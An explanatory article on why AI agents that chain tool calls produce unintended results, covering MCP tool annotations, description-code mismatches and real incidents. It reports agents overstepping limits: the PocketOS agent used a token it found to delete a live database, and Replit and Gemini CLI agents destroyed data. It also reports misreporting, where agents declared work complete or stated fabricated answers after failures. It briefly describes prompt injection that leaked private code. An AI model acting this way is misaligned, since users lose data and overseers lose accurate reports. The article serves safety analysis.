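# When an AI Agent Chains Tool Calls: Unintended Interactions and the Missing Model of What Tools Change

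## What is a tool call, and what can it change?

An AI agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, together with software through which it can act. On its own, the model produces only text. To book a table or correct a customer's record, it needs *tools*, which are functions that a developer supplies and other software runs at the model's request. A *tool call* is one such request, which names a function and gives the arguments to run it with. Most nontrivial tasks take several calls, and the results of earlier calls shape later ones. Even if every call in such a chain works, the outcome can be one that nobody wanted.

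Agents now use tools more to change things than to look things up. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) sorted 177,436 public tools by what they do and estimated their use from download counts. Tools that modify something outside the model, such as by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% of estimated use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The trend is clear, although downloads are an imperfect proxy because a downloaded tool may never run.

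### The agent loop

van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Large Language Models*, reduce the design of an agent to a sum: a model plus a harness, meaning the ordinary code that wraps around the model, builds its prompts and runs its tools. The application that does this job also goes by the name *host*, the term used from here on.

Suppose a user types: "Move Thursday's budget meeting to Friday at ten and email everyone the details." The work then goes round a loop.

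1. The host sends the model the request, along with a list of the available tools.
2. The model picks a tool, here a calendar search, and writes out a structured request with the tool's name and its arguments.
3. The host reads that request and runs the function.
4. The host adds the result to the *context*, which is all the text the model has before it, and sends the whole of it back to the model.
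5. The model chooses again. It may call another tool, such as the one that moves the meeting, or write a final answer, which ends the loop.

Anthropic's *How tool use works* tells developers, "The model never runs anything on its own." For a few tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, so several calls may run before the developer's application receives a response. A model may also request more than one call in a single turn, and OpenAI's *Function calling* advises developers to assume that it will. When this happens, the model chooses the second call without having seen the result of the first.

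### What the model knows about a tool

The list of tools in step 1 consists of short definitions. One for the calendar might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "move_event",
  "description": "Move a calendar event to a new start time.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "event_id": { "type": "string", "description": "Which event to move" },
      "new_start": { "type": "string", "description": "New date and time" }
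    },
    "required": ["event_id", "new_start"]
  }
}
```

The model calls the tool by writing its name. The description is nearly all the information the model has about what the tool is for and whether it suits the task. The input schema specifies two required text arguments. Software can check a call against the schema, and OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes the model's arguments fit it. The schema constrains the form of the call but doesn't specify what happens when the function runs.

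All of this reaches the model as text. *Define tools* shows how Anthropic's system inserts the definitions into the prompt before the conversation, and OpenAI's does much the same. This is why developers emphasize good descriptions, which Anthropic calls "by far the most important factor in tool performance". OpenAI suggests an "intern test" of whether a person could use the function correctly given only what the model gets.

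The model does not see a tool's code. Suppose the function behind `move_event` also looks for a free meeting room at the new time and changes the booking if the old room is taken. That would be a sensible feature, but nobody could guess it from the definition above.

Many tools reach agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 (Granados, 2026, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*). A program called an MCP server offers a list of tools in the format above, and any host that supports the protocol can fetch the list and call those tools. The server can also label tools, for example as "read-only", but these labels may be inaccurate. The maintainers report close to half a billion downloads a month of the main software kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

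### State, effects and what the agent can see

The *state* is everything outside the model that tool calls can read or change, such as files, records, messages and bookings. An *effect* is a change that a call makes to the state. When the agent moves the budget meeting, the new time in the calendar is the effect the user wanted. The new room is a *side effect*, which is an effect that the caller did not ask for or does not expect. Programmers often use "side effect" more loosely, for anything a function changes besides returning a value. In Anthropic's guide, for example, sending an email is an action with side effects even when the user asked for the email. The narrower sense is more useful here because it picks out the changes an agent is likely to miss.

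A call, then, is a step from one state to another. The three calls in the meeting task look like this:

```
s0 --search--> s0 --move--> s1 --email--> s2
```

The search doesn't change the state. The move changes the event's time and room, producing state s1, and the email puts a message in the guests' inboxes, producing s2. Each call also returns some text, such as "Event moved", which the host adds to the context. The state itself isn't added, so the model chooses its next call based on the text.

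*Callability Is Not Operability* (Wang, 2026) models the effect of an operation with a transition rule, P(s′ | s, u), the probability that operation u turns state s into state s′. A separate function determines how much of what has happened the interface shows to the agent. Different histories can therefore leave the world in different states but produce the same observation. If those states call for different next steps, a more capable AI model can make a better guess about which state the world is in, but it cannot guarantee the right step in both.

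The `send_email` function in OpenAI's sample code is a stand-in for demonstration. It prints its inputs and returns the status "sent" without sending anything. The sample reply to the user then states that the email has gone to Bob. This is reasonable given what was in the context, since a working email function could have returned the same status.

An agent can check its work by calling another tool, such as one that rereads a calendar entry after the agent has moved it. But that call also returns text, which covers only the part of the state that the tool reports on, at the moment it ran. Meanwhile, other people and programs keep changing the state. Some state is also hidden from the agent by design. Under the guidance in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server that keeps a shopping basket stores the contents itself and gives the model an identifier, such as `bsk_a1b2c3`, to pass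 from call to call. If the server empties baskets after a day without activity, the state changes without a tool call.

### From computing to the irreversible

Calls differ a good deal in what they can do to the state.

| Kind of call | Everyday example | What happens to the state |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Convert 80 euros to dollars at a given rate | Nothing changes |
| Read | Look up the time of a train | Nothing the user cares about changes |
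| Write | Move a calendar entry | Something changes, and another call can change it back |
| Irreversible | Send an email to a customer | Something changes, and no later call can take it back |

Stein's classification is coarser, dividing tools into reasoning, perception and action tools. Wang's classifies changes more finely and adds a category for operations that one can compensate for. For example, a refund returns the money for a purchase, but both the purchase and the refund remain on the record.

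These labels describe individual calls better than they describe tools. For example, the MCP specification includes a tool called `execute_sql`, which accepts any database query as a string. Depending on the query, it can read a customer's address or delete the customer's record. Tools that control a web browser or a whole computer are broader still, and Stein attributes the growth in action tools mainly to general-purpose tools like these. Knowing which tools an agent has may therefore not reveal much about what it will do with them.

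Irreversible tool calls seem to be rare. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic had Claude assess 998,481 calls made through the company's public interface, and 0.8% looked irreversible. But Claude was inferring from context, and the researchers could not tell whether some of the actions were simulated. They could also examine only individual calls and could not reconstruct the sequences they formed. A long run of edits, each easy to reverse on its own, can produce a result that is very hard to undo, and a count of single calls would not show this.

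### Why nobody has reviewed the sequence

Ordinary programs also call functions that change things, but a programmer decides the order of the calls beforehand. The team can read and test the code before any customer uses it. If moving a meeting changes the room, somebody has a chance to notice that the notification must go out afterwards and include the new room.

In an agent, the model selects tools and constructs their arguments at run time, so the sequence of calls can vary between runs even when the inputs are similar. *ChainFuzzer* (Wu, Nan and colleagues, 2026) treats this as the main difference from a scripted workflow. Developers generally can't review every possible sequence in advance. OpenAI recommends offering a model fewer than 20 functions at the start of a turn, but even 20 tools allow 20⁵, or 3.2 million, different sequences of five calls, before counting the arguments. A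 developer could study the 20 tools individually, but since a host may draw its tools from several MCP servers, there may be no single developer who has seen them all.

OpenAI advises developers to merge functions that are always called one after another into a single function. This puts that part of the sequence back into code that people can review, but only for combinations that someone has foreseen.

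Human approval is another safeguard, and the MCP specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. But people tire of approving calls. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, new users approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. An approval prompt also usually concerns only one call, and even an attentive person may know no more about that call's side effects than the model does.

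### Composition failures and their neighbours

The meeting task can go wrong if the calendar function changes the room without reporting it. Suppose the agent searches the calendar, learns that the meeting is in Room 4, and moves it to Friday at ten. Room 4 is taken then, so the function books Room 7 and returns "Event moved". The agent then emails the guests that the meeting is on Friday at ten in Room 4. On Friday, some guests follow the email to Room 4 and others follow the calendar to Room 7, so the meeting starts late.

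This is a *composition failure*, a sequence in which each call does what the tool's developer built it to do, but nobody wanted the combined result. The search was accurate when it ran, and the move and the email both worked.

A bad plan differs from an unintended interaction, although the tools may work perfectly in both. If the agent had moved the wrong meeting, that call would have been a mistake whatever came before or after it. In the room mix-up, no call looks wrong by itself, and the harm comes from how one call affects another. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because a good human assistant might have checked the calendar entry again before writing to everyone, and one can fairly call the omission poor planning. The strength of that criticism depends on what the agent could have known, and it had little reason to check based on a one-line description of `move_event`.

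A composition failure also differs from a faulty tool, such as a calendar function that returns "Event moved" without moving anything. Van Duijn and colleagues list the usual problems as a service that is down, a tool that returns an unexpected error, and a logical mistake in the model's plan. The basic repair they describe is to feed the error message back to the model so that it can try something else, but the room mix-up produces no error message.

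Another category is malicious instructions, which an attacker plants in a web page or an email. The agent reads them while working, and the model follows them as though the user had written them, producing a result intended by the attacker rather than the user.

Real cases often mix these causes. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that has to find a patch for a software bug. It searches the web, downloads a promising result, saves it as a file and runs the file. Each step is reasonable for the task, but together they turn a stranger's text into a running program. If the text is malicious, an attacker is involved, but the attack also depends on the combination of tools and on a plan with no check in it. In Wang's leading example, an agent makes a payment that goes through, but the reply is lost and the agent receives only a timeout. It tries again, and the customer is charged twice. The double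 charge required both a connection fault and the model's decision to retry.

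## How can calls that each work produce a result nobody wanted?

Telephone engineers met this problem decades before AI agents existed and called it *feature interaction*. Telephone companies sell optional features, which different teams may write and test separately. Call screening lets a subscriber bar a phone from calling certain numbers, and call forwarding lets a subscriber send incoming calls to another number. If two parents bar the family phone from calling a chat line, and a neighbour forwards his own phone to that line, a child who rings the neighbour gets through to the chat line. The screening software correctly found that the dialled number was not barred, and the forwarding software correctly sent the call on. Tests of either feature alone would find no bug, because nobody has to decide whether "calling a number" means dialling it or reaching it until the features are used together.

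In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents. They locate the risk less in individual tool calls than in how tools, data and context combine. The problem is harder for agents than for the telephone exchange, where call forwarding follows a fixed rule that an engineer can read. The link between two tools is usually the model itself, which follows no such rule.

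Tool calls can interact in at least five ways. A later call may rely on a condition that an earlier one failed to establish, or a call may have an indirect effect that its caller doesn't know about. Two calls may use the same resource. Several calls may each be acceptable but break a limit together, and one call may send data from another somewhere it shouldn't go. These overlap, and a real incident often involves more than one.

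### A condition that an earlier call failed to establish

Many calls do what the caller expects only if a certain condition, which programmers call a *precondition*, is already true. Often an earlier call is meant to make it true. If that call fails and the agent doesn't notice, the later call may still run and do something else.

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, was trying out Gemini CLI, an agent from Google that runs commands on the user's computer. He asked it to rename the folder it was working in and to move the contents into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". His reconstruction, as retold in WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025), runs like this:

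1. The agent noted that it could not rename a folder it was inside. It proposed to create the new folder first and then move the files.
2. It ran `mkdir`, the command that creates a folder. The command failed, but the agent carried on as though the folder existed.
3. It ran the Windows `move` command with the missing folder as the destination. If the destination doesn't exist, `move` treats it as a new name for the file.
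4. The first file therefore became a file called "anuraag_xyz project". The next file took the same name and overwrote it, and so on until only the last one remained.

Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, adds that the agent then listed the original folder, saw no files and declared this stage of the work complete. This check could not show whether the move had succeeded, because the original folder would be empty either way. Listing the new folder would have exposed the problem. So would a check straight after `mkdir`, before any file had moved, and Gupta faults the agent for omitting that check.

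Parts of the reconstruction are doubtful. Gupta wrote that he knew almost nothing about how the Windows tool works and that he had produced the analysis with the help of AI. Readers disputed it on Hacker News, a programmers' forum, in a thread that frontpage reproduces. One said that `move` refuses to put many files under one name and stops with an error. Another said that Windows would have created the missing folder. Several couldn't find the behaviour Gupta described in the Microsoft documentation he cited. Someone also pointed out that his version should have left one file with the folder's name, but the output showed none. The readers also disagreed with one another, so the files may have disappeared in some other way.

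The interaction doesn't depend on that detail. Readers who tried the equivalent Linux command, `mv`, found that when the destination is missing, it renames a single file without an error but reports an error if given several files. So the same command either moves a single file into the folder or renames it, depending on whether an earlier command worked.

The `mkdir` call failed, but refusing to create a folder can be correct behaviour, for instance if the location is off limits, as some readers suspected. The next call depends on whether the refusal reaches the model and whether the model acts on it. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested this by injecting faults into tools that worked on real files and databases. In 2,100 runs with four agents, correct recovery ranged from 19% to 68%, and 6% to 26% of runs ended with a wrong answer stated as fact.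 The type of fault mattered more than the model. Agents seem to cope worst when a failed step resembles a successful one. Outright denials tended to lead to an honest report of failure, while faults that returned partial data led to fabrication in up to 38% of runs.

### An effect the caller does not know about

The calendar function that changed the meeting room without notice had an effect of this kind. A much more damaging one came to light in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software for running car-rental businesses.

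PocketOS was using the programming agent Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. heise online's *AI agent deletes data* relates chief executive Jer Crane's account of what happened. The agent was doing routine work in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It decided to fix this by deleting a *volume*, a unit of storage at PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. It found an access token elsewhere in the company's files and used it to send the deletion request. The whole incident took nine seconds and removed the live database.

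Crane had created the token for adding and removing web domains. He says the company did not know that it also permitted every other operation, including deleting volumes. The volume also contained its own backups. In his post, which Readwise reproduces, Crane quotes a line from Railway's documentation, according to which wiping a volume deletes all backups, and complains that the line was hard to find. PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old.

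Railway's own account differs somewhat. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the company's Abdelwahab writes that narrower tokens were available but that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. He adds that the deletion made the backups "look unavailable" to the customer, and that Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

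Railway also changed how deletion works. A volume deleted through the website had always stayed recoverable for 48 hours, but a program that sent the same request directly to Railway deleted the volume at once. Anyone who knew the operation only from the website had good reason to think it was reversible. The 48-hour delay now applies to both routes, and Railway delays the deletion of backups too.

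This is only partly a composition failure, because nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. When asked later to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. That explanation is weak evidence of what went on in the model, because it is generated text, but the deletion was plainly a bad decision. The hidden effect is a separate problem, since an engineer with a good reason to delete that volume could have lost the backups in the same way.

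In July 2025 an agent from Replit, a company that makes programming tools, deleted the live database of a firm called SaaStr. The incident report blamed the use of one database for both the agent's development work and the live site. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, recreated the situation offline. They gave agents a bug to fix in a project whose automatic tests used the live database, and made a control version whose tests used a temporary one. Current models wiped live data in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. Careful programmers run the tests after fixing a bug, but doing so caused harm here because the tests used the live database.

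The researchers also added warnings after each tool output in their replications of different incidents. A warning that named the hazard and its consequence lowered harm for all five models, to 2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A note of the same length that didn't mention the hazard left harm between 83% and 98%. This supports the idea that the agents lacked information about effects. But a note that gave only the fact, without its consequence, left most of the harm in place. Being told that the tests use the live database is evidently not enough if the model doesn't work out what running them will do.

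Agents also often fail to notice such effects afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 68% of the reports that describe the agent's reaction, the agent continued as if nothing had gone wrong.

### Two calls that touch the same resource

Two programming agents start from the same version of a shared file that contains a price list. One adds a product, the other corrects a price, and each saves the whole file. The second save erases the change made by the agent that saved first. Both saves succeed, and neither agent receives an error. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) lists this as one of eight ways the effects of tool calls can go wrong. Some of the others, such as a payment made twice or a refund for a payment that never happened, arise when an agent cannot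 tell whether a call worked.

Two effects *commute* if they give the same result in either order. Adding two items to a stock count gives the same total whichever is added first, so those effects commute. Setting a delivery address to Leeds and setting it to York do not, because the later call overwrites the earlier one. If two effects don't commute and nothing fixes their order, the outcome depends on timing.

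As Trofimov and Novikov point out, commutativity is a property of a pair of operations. A developer who looks only at the address tool can't tell what else will write to the same record. Whether two operations commute can also depend on the state. Two withdrawals of 60 euros from an account holding 200 leave 80 in either order. If the account holds 100 and can't go below zero, only the first withdrawal succeeds, so who gets the money depends on the order.

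The second party can also be a person. If an agent reads a document, a colleague edits it, and the agent then saves its own revision over it, the colleague's edit is lost. A single agent's calls can also conflict with each other when the model requests two in one turn and the host runs them at the same time.

### A limit that calls break together

Trofimov and Novikov's opening example is a trip with a budget of 1,500 euros. To save time, the agent books a flight for 900 euros and a hotel for 700 in parallel. Both bookings succeed. The budget is an *invariant*, a condition that must hold throughout a task or at its end, and it concerns the sum of the prices. Checking each call against it separately doesn't help:

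```
flight:            900 <= 1500   passes
hotel:             700 <= 1500   passes
both:  900 + 700 = 1600 > 1500   over budget by 100
```

If a spending limit applies to each call separately, n calls can together spend up to n times the limit. Here, checking each booking separately would have let the agent spend up to 3,000 euros.

The agent then abandons the trip and cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable, so the traveller has paid 900 euros for a flight and has nowhere to stay. This is within the budget, so a final check on spending alone would pass, even though the outcome is worse for the traveller than going 100 euros over. The task had a second, unwritten invariant that the flight and the hotel are worth having only together.

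Booking in sequence with a running total solves part of this. After the flight, 600 euros remain, and the check blocks the hotel booking before the agent pays for it. But the agent still holds a ticket it can't return, and it may find no hotel for 600. It would do better to get both prices before booking either. This requires tools that can quote a price without booking, and some prices emerge only during negotiation, where making an offer already has an effect.

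An agent that booked despite knowing both prices planned badly. The case for an interaction is stronger when the price becomes known only at booking, or when separate agents draw on one budget and none of them sees the total. A company might require approval for refunds above 500 euros. If three agents each refunded 400 euros to the same customer, each would comply with the rule, but the company would pay out 1,200 euros without anyone's approval.

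### Data that reaches the wrong place through another call

Data can reach a place it shouldn't through permitted steps, just as the child's telephone call reached a barred number through a permitted one. Doshi and colleagues cite a case on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. An agent read sensitive files in a private repository and then published their contents in a public commit or pull request, which are ways of submitting changes to code. Programming agents normally read private files and submit public changes, so a permission system that considers one call at a time may allow both. The private text passes from the first call to the second through the model's context.

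In that case an attacker had planted the instructions. Data can also leak along the same path without an attacker, as when an agent moves a work meeting and tells colleagues about the medical appointment that conflicted with it. In both cases, the email or publishing tool cannot trace where its text came from. The model may also rephrase the text before passing it on, so a filter that looks for the original words can miss it.

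The flow can also do harm in the opposite direction, when untrusted data reaches a powerful tool. For example, Wu and colleagues describe an agent that downloads a software patch from the web and runs it. Leaks are also difficult because no later call can repair them, since an agent can delete a public post but can't make people forget what they read there.

### What the incident records count

No count of incidents appears to separate composition failures from other agent errors. The closest figure comes from Wang and colleagues, who gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. Of the 72 with real-world harm, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task asked but missed an ordinary hazard, such as the shared database. That description fits many composition failures, but also a single command that was destructive on its own. When a report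 gives several causes, the researchers record the one closest to the agent's decision, which tends to hide the role of other calls.

Other collections classify incidents differently. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, list 487 records, of which 92 are safety failures without an adversary. Their labels include who acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered real harm. They warn against estimating failure rates from the registry, since it contains only what people chose to disclose. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) analyses 695 incidents, selected because the failure arose between an agent and the people using or encountering it. The study of file damage sorts causes by whether they lie with the model, the software that runs its calls or the user who approves them.

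The PocketOS incident shows why composition failures would be hard to count. An investigator could accurately classify it as an agent exceeding its task, a token with too much authority, a missing confirmation step, or backups kept in the wrong place. To tell whether an incident was a composition failure, the investigator needs the sequence of calls and the state before each one. Wang and colleagues observe that public reports describe the outcome but rarely the mechanism.

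## What do tool descriptions leave out?

*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) pairs the tool description "Search local files by name" with five invented pieces of code. Depending on the version, the tool also searches the user's cloud storage, indexes the whole disk first, gives every user of the computer full access to the folder, uploads the search term to a remote server, or deletes the file instead of finding it. All five versions take one text argument, the name, and can share one input schema, so a host that validates calls against the schema would accept calls to any of them.

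A schema can't distinguish these tools because it describes the request, not what the server does with it. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), schemas may use the full vocabulary of a standard called JSON Schema, so a developer can require a room number only for meetings held in person. A tool can also have an output schema, which specifies the format of its result. Both kinds of schema still describe only the data passed between host and server, not the files, bookings or messages that the call changes.

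Tool schemas are generally valid, but the descriptions often lack detail. Afsar (2026), in *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, drew 400 locally installed servers at random from MCP's official directory. The 195 that started had 2,766 tools, none with a fatal schema error. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) examines 1,856 tools. All had a name, a description and an input schema, but about 65% of the descriptions gave only the tool's basic function.

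### Four hints about effects

In March 2025, MCP added *annotations*, which are optional labels that a server can attach to a tool to describe its effects. The definitions and defaults below come from the Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*. The uses come from *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary*, a March 2026 blog post by the protocol's maintainers.

| Annotation | Meaning if true | Default | What a host might do if true |
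|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy or overwrite things, not just add them | true | Warn the user first |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect | false | Retry after a failure |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with an open-ended outside world, such as the web | true | Treat the output as possibly untrustworthy |

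By default, a host should assume that an unlabeled tool may change things, destroy data, have further effects each time it runs, and reach outside systems. A server therefore adds information only when it labels a tool as safer than these defaults, for example with `readOnlyHint: true`.

A careful developer could label the calendar tool `move_event` like this:

```json
"annotations": {
  "readOnlyHint": false,
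  "destructiveHint": true,
  "idempotentHint": true,
  "openWorldHint": false
}
```

These labels are complete and reasonable. The tool overwrites the old time, and moving a meeting twice to Friday at ten has the same result as moving it once. But no combination of the four values can express that the tool may also change the room, which the agent needed to know before it emailed the guests.

The labels also apply to a whole tool rather than to each call, so `execute_sql` has the same labels whether it looks up an address or deletes every customer. And "destructive" is a poor guide to what is irreversible, because it contrasts with "additive". A developer could honestly set `destructiveHint` to false on an email tool, since sending an email only adds a message, even though a sent email can't be taken back.

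### Hints and contracts

The specification requires hosts to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The server's developer writes the annotations and the protocol has no step that verifies them, so a tool labeled read-only can still delete the user's files.

According to the maintainers' post, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, wondered during the review of the annotations how a host could use a flag "knowing that it's not trustable". Basil Hosmer went further and argued that hosts should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's display title. As a compromise, the rule calls every annotation a hint, has hosts distrust hints by default, and lets each host decide how much to trust a particular server's hints.

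The cautious defaults make trust more important, because a hint adds information only when it marks a tool as safer than the default, and those hints are the dangerous ones to get wrong. If a host wrongly treats a tool as destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly treats the tool as read-only, the user may lose files. A company that runs its own servers can reasonably rely on the hints. According to the maintainers, though, most hosts don't distinguish between servers and treat the user's decision to install one as the sign of trust.

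The post also separates hints from contracts. A hint informs a decision and remains useful even if some servers get it wrong, while a contract enforces something. If a proposed label is useful only when it is true, the maintainers want the guarantee to come from elsewhere, such as the authorization system or the software that runs the tool. For example, a network block can stop a tool from sending data out, which a label can't do.

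Programmers also use *contract* to mean a statement of what must be true before a call and what will be true after it, in a form that software can check. Annotations aren't contracts in this sense either, because they don't state preconditions or identify what changes.

### What servers declare

Trofimov and Novikov measured how servers use the four labels. They took a snapshot of the official registry on 27 July 2026 and asked all 9,234 servers with a remote address for their lists of tools. Of these, 4,838 returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. At least one annotation was present on 74.0% of the tools, but a single publisher supplied 45.0% of the tools and filled in all four labels on every one. Without that publisher, the share with any annotation falls to 52.8%.

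A filled-in field also doesn't show that anybody thought about the tool. The most common combination of labels (read-only, non-destructive, idempotent and open-world) covers 39.9% of all tools, but only 7.3% of those from other publishers.

`destructiveHint` is the only one of the four hints that deals directly with damage, and 65.8% of tools set it. On most of these it adds no information, because the tool also has `readOnlyHint: true`, and a tool that changes nothing can't destroy anything. Only 12.9% of tools have a meaningful label for whether their changes are destructive, and 3.1% have a warning that they are. Without the large publisher, the figures are similar, at 11.7% and 3.2%. The 12.9% figure overstates the gap, because a tool correctly marked read-only needs no second label. The 26.0% of tools with no annotations are more worrying.

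The census covers only remote servers that answered. Another 9,454 servers had no remote address, and Trofimov and Novikov would have had to run the servers' code to inspect them. Afsar's random sample includes locally installed servers, and 58.8% of their tools had no annotations, compared with 47.2% in the census without its largest publisher. Of the 194 servers with tools, 72 annotated every tool and 122 annotated none, which suggests that developers decide once for the whole server. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities* reports an even smaller share of annotated tools, 325 of 1,856.

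These counts also cover only what servers declare, because Trofimov and Novikov didn't call any of the tools. Some tools may be safer than their labels suggest, for instance because they ignore a repeated request, and others may be more dangerous.

### What hosts do with the labels

Even an accurate label helps only if a host acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of 41 open-source hosts and agent-building toolkits to see how they behave by default. In 39 of them, marking a tool as destructive changes nothing. Those that ask for approval do so with or without the label, and the rest ignore it. Of the two exceptions, Codex CLI uses the annotations to decide whether to ask, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. In 32 of the 41, an ordinary MCP call runs without approval.

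Server developers often leave it to the host to confirm destructive tool calls. The researchers estimate that 90% of destructive tools have no built-in confirmation step. The developer of one mapping server turned its confirmation step off by default, reasoning that hosts "gate destructive tool calls themselves".

Yao and colleagues also calculated what would happen if hosts followed the specification's cautious defaults and asked for approval for every tool not labelled read-only or non-destructive. They paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 applications. At present, 60.7% of these pairs have no enforced approval, and the change would cut this to 5.4%. It would also greatly increase the number of prompts. Among tools that a keyword search wrongly flagged as destructive, the share of pairs in which the user has to approve a call would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%. People who already approve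 most prompts automatically would probably read these even less carefully, so protection is likely to improve less than coverage.

The remaining 5.4% are destructive tools labeled as safe. Some developers may have applied these labels honestly, since the researchers count sending a message as destructive and MCP's own definition arguably doesn't.

### Descriptions compared with code

Annotations aside, the model depends on the description, so it matters whether the description is accurate. Shi and colleagues set out to check this on a large scale. They separate a tool's function, Φ, from its effects on the environment, Ψ, and compare what the description claims with what the code actually does:

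```
inconsistent if   Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act   or   Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim
```

The second condition holds when the code has any effect that the description leaves out. A calendar tool would meet this condition if it changed the room and its description didn't include that change.

The researchers collected 19,200 tools from 2,214 servers written in Python. Of these tools, 2,170 had no description. The researchers compared the other 17,030 descriptions with the code and found that 1,907 (11.2%) were inconsistent with it. At least one inconsistency appeared in 35% of servers. The most common problem was a description that overstated what the code does. Undisclosed side effects were the main problem in 24.8% of the inconsistent tools, or about 470 tools, which is 2.8% of those compared.

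One tool described as saving code to a file also changed the file's permissions. Another, described as converting a local PDF, uploaded it to an outside service. A tool for placing orders on an exchange was described as requiring the user's approval before each order, but its code submitted orders directly. An agent that relied on that description would have had good reason to skip its own check.

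A language model made these judgements. The researchers prompted it once to say whether the description and code agreed and once to say whether they disagreed, then used a further prompt to settle any conflict. They checked 400 results by hand, half from each verdict, and found 8 tools wrongly judged inconsistent and 5 wrongly judged consistent. The model judged about 15,000 tools consistent, so even a low miss rate would leave many inconsistent tools uncounted. If the sample's error rates held for all the tools, about 13% would actually be inconsistent.

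The share of tools with hidden side effects is probably also an underestimate. Each tool counts only under its main problem, and the analysis follows function calls three levels deep within the server's own project, so it can't detect effects inside an outside service. When PocketOS lost its database, for example, Railway's system removed the backups along with the volume. A tool that passed on the deletion request could have a description that matched its code and still leave the agent unaware of the backups.

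### What two protocol revisions added

The November 2025 revision of MCP introduced *tasks* as an experimental feature. When a call takes a long time, the server can return a task handle, an identifier the host can use later to check whether the work has finished. But as Trofimov and Novikov point out, the handle provides no way to undo the work. Cancelling a task asks the server to stop but doesn't reverse what has already happened. The connection can also fail before the handle arrives, and then the host still doesn't know what became of the call.

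The July 2026 revision made MCP's core stateless. The protocol no longer maintains a session linking one call to the next, so any copy of a server can handle any request. Servers that need to keep state between calls rely instead on identifiers, such as `bsk_a1b2c3` for a shopping basket. The revision also moved tasks into an optional extension.

Model Context Protocol's *2026 07 28 release candidate* (2026) presents these identifiers as an improvement because they make the state "visible to the model rather than hidden away". A model can indeed now see that two calls concern the same basket. But the specification treats such an identifier as an ordinary string, and the host's software can't tell from the tool definitions which tools fill the basket and which empty it.

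The same revision changed how a server asks the user a question in the middle of a call. The maintainers' example is "Delete 3 files?" Such a question is about as close as MCP comes to disclosing what a particular call will do before it runs. Servers rarely ask such questions. Yao and colleagues found tools that ask before a destructive action in only 21 of 1,000 code repositories. Of the 32 hosts and toolkits without an approval step, 26 don't show these questions to the user by default.

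The published list of changes for July includes none to the annotations. Trofimov and Novikov name eight things a host would need from a tool to prevent the failures in their catalogue. The annotations partly cover only one of these, through `idempotentHint`, which indicates that repeating a call is safe. A host can't learn from the annotations whether a call took effect, how to cancel it, whether the server can hold it back, or which other operations it conflicts with.

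### Proposals for more, and the case for fewer

In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol's maintainers counted five open proposals for new annotations or related features. One of them, SEP-1913, written by staff at GitHub and OpenAI, would let servers mark results as private or sensitive and keep those marks attached as an agent works. This could help a host detect when a combination of tools makes data theft possible. A related proposal from the same period, SEP-1862, would let a host request labels for a specific call before making it. An `execute_sql` call that only reads could then have a different label from one that deletes.

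The protocol had adopted none of these by late November 2026, according to the official Model Context Protocol list of accepted and final proposals. An interest group formed in April 2026 to consider them, but its Model Context Protocol charter only lets it make recommendations. The next version is due on 30 March 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (2026). Proposals must normally be final two and a half months before a release, which would mean mid-January for this one.

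There is a good case for this caution. Keeping labels optional makes servers easy to publish, and each of the four existing labels corresponds to something a host can do. Jonathan Hefner, a maintainer, objected to an early draft of one proposal because he couldn't see how it would change a host's behavior. A company that runs both the host and the servers can already add its own fields, and the maintainers would like to see ideas proved that way first. Many developers of autonomous agents wouldn't use more labels, because they find confirmation prompts a nuisance and prefer to run the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little harm.

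The measurements mostly support the maintainers. If 39 of 41 hosts and toolkits ignore `destructiveHint`, a fifth or sixth hint may do little good, and compulsory fields would encourage developers to paste the same values everywhere. But hosts may ignore the labels partly because so many tools lack them. In that case, waiting for host developers to show interest first could mean that tools still lack labels and hosts still ignore them.

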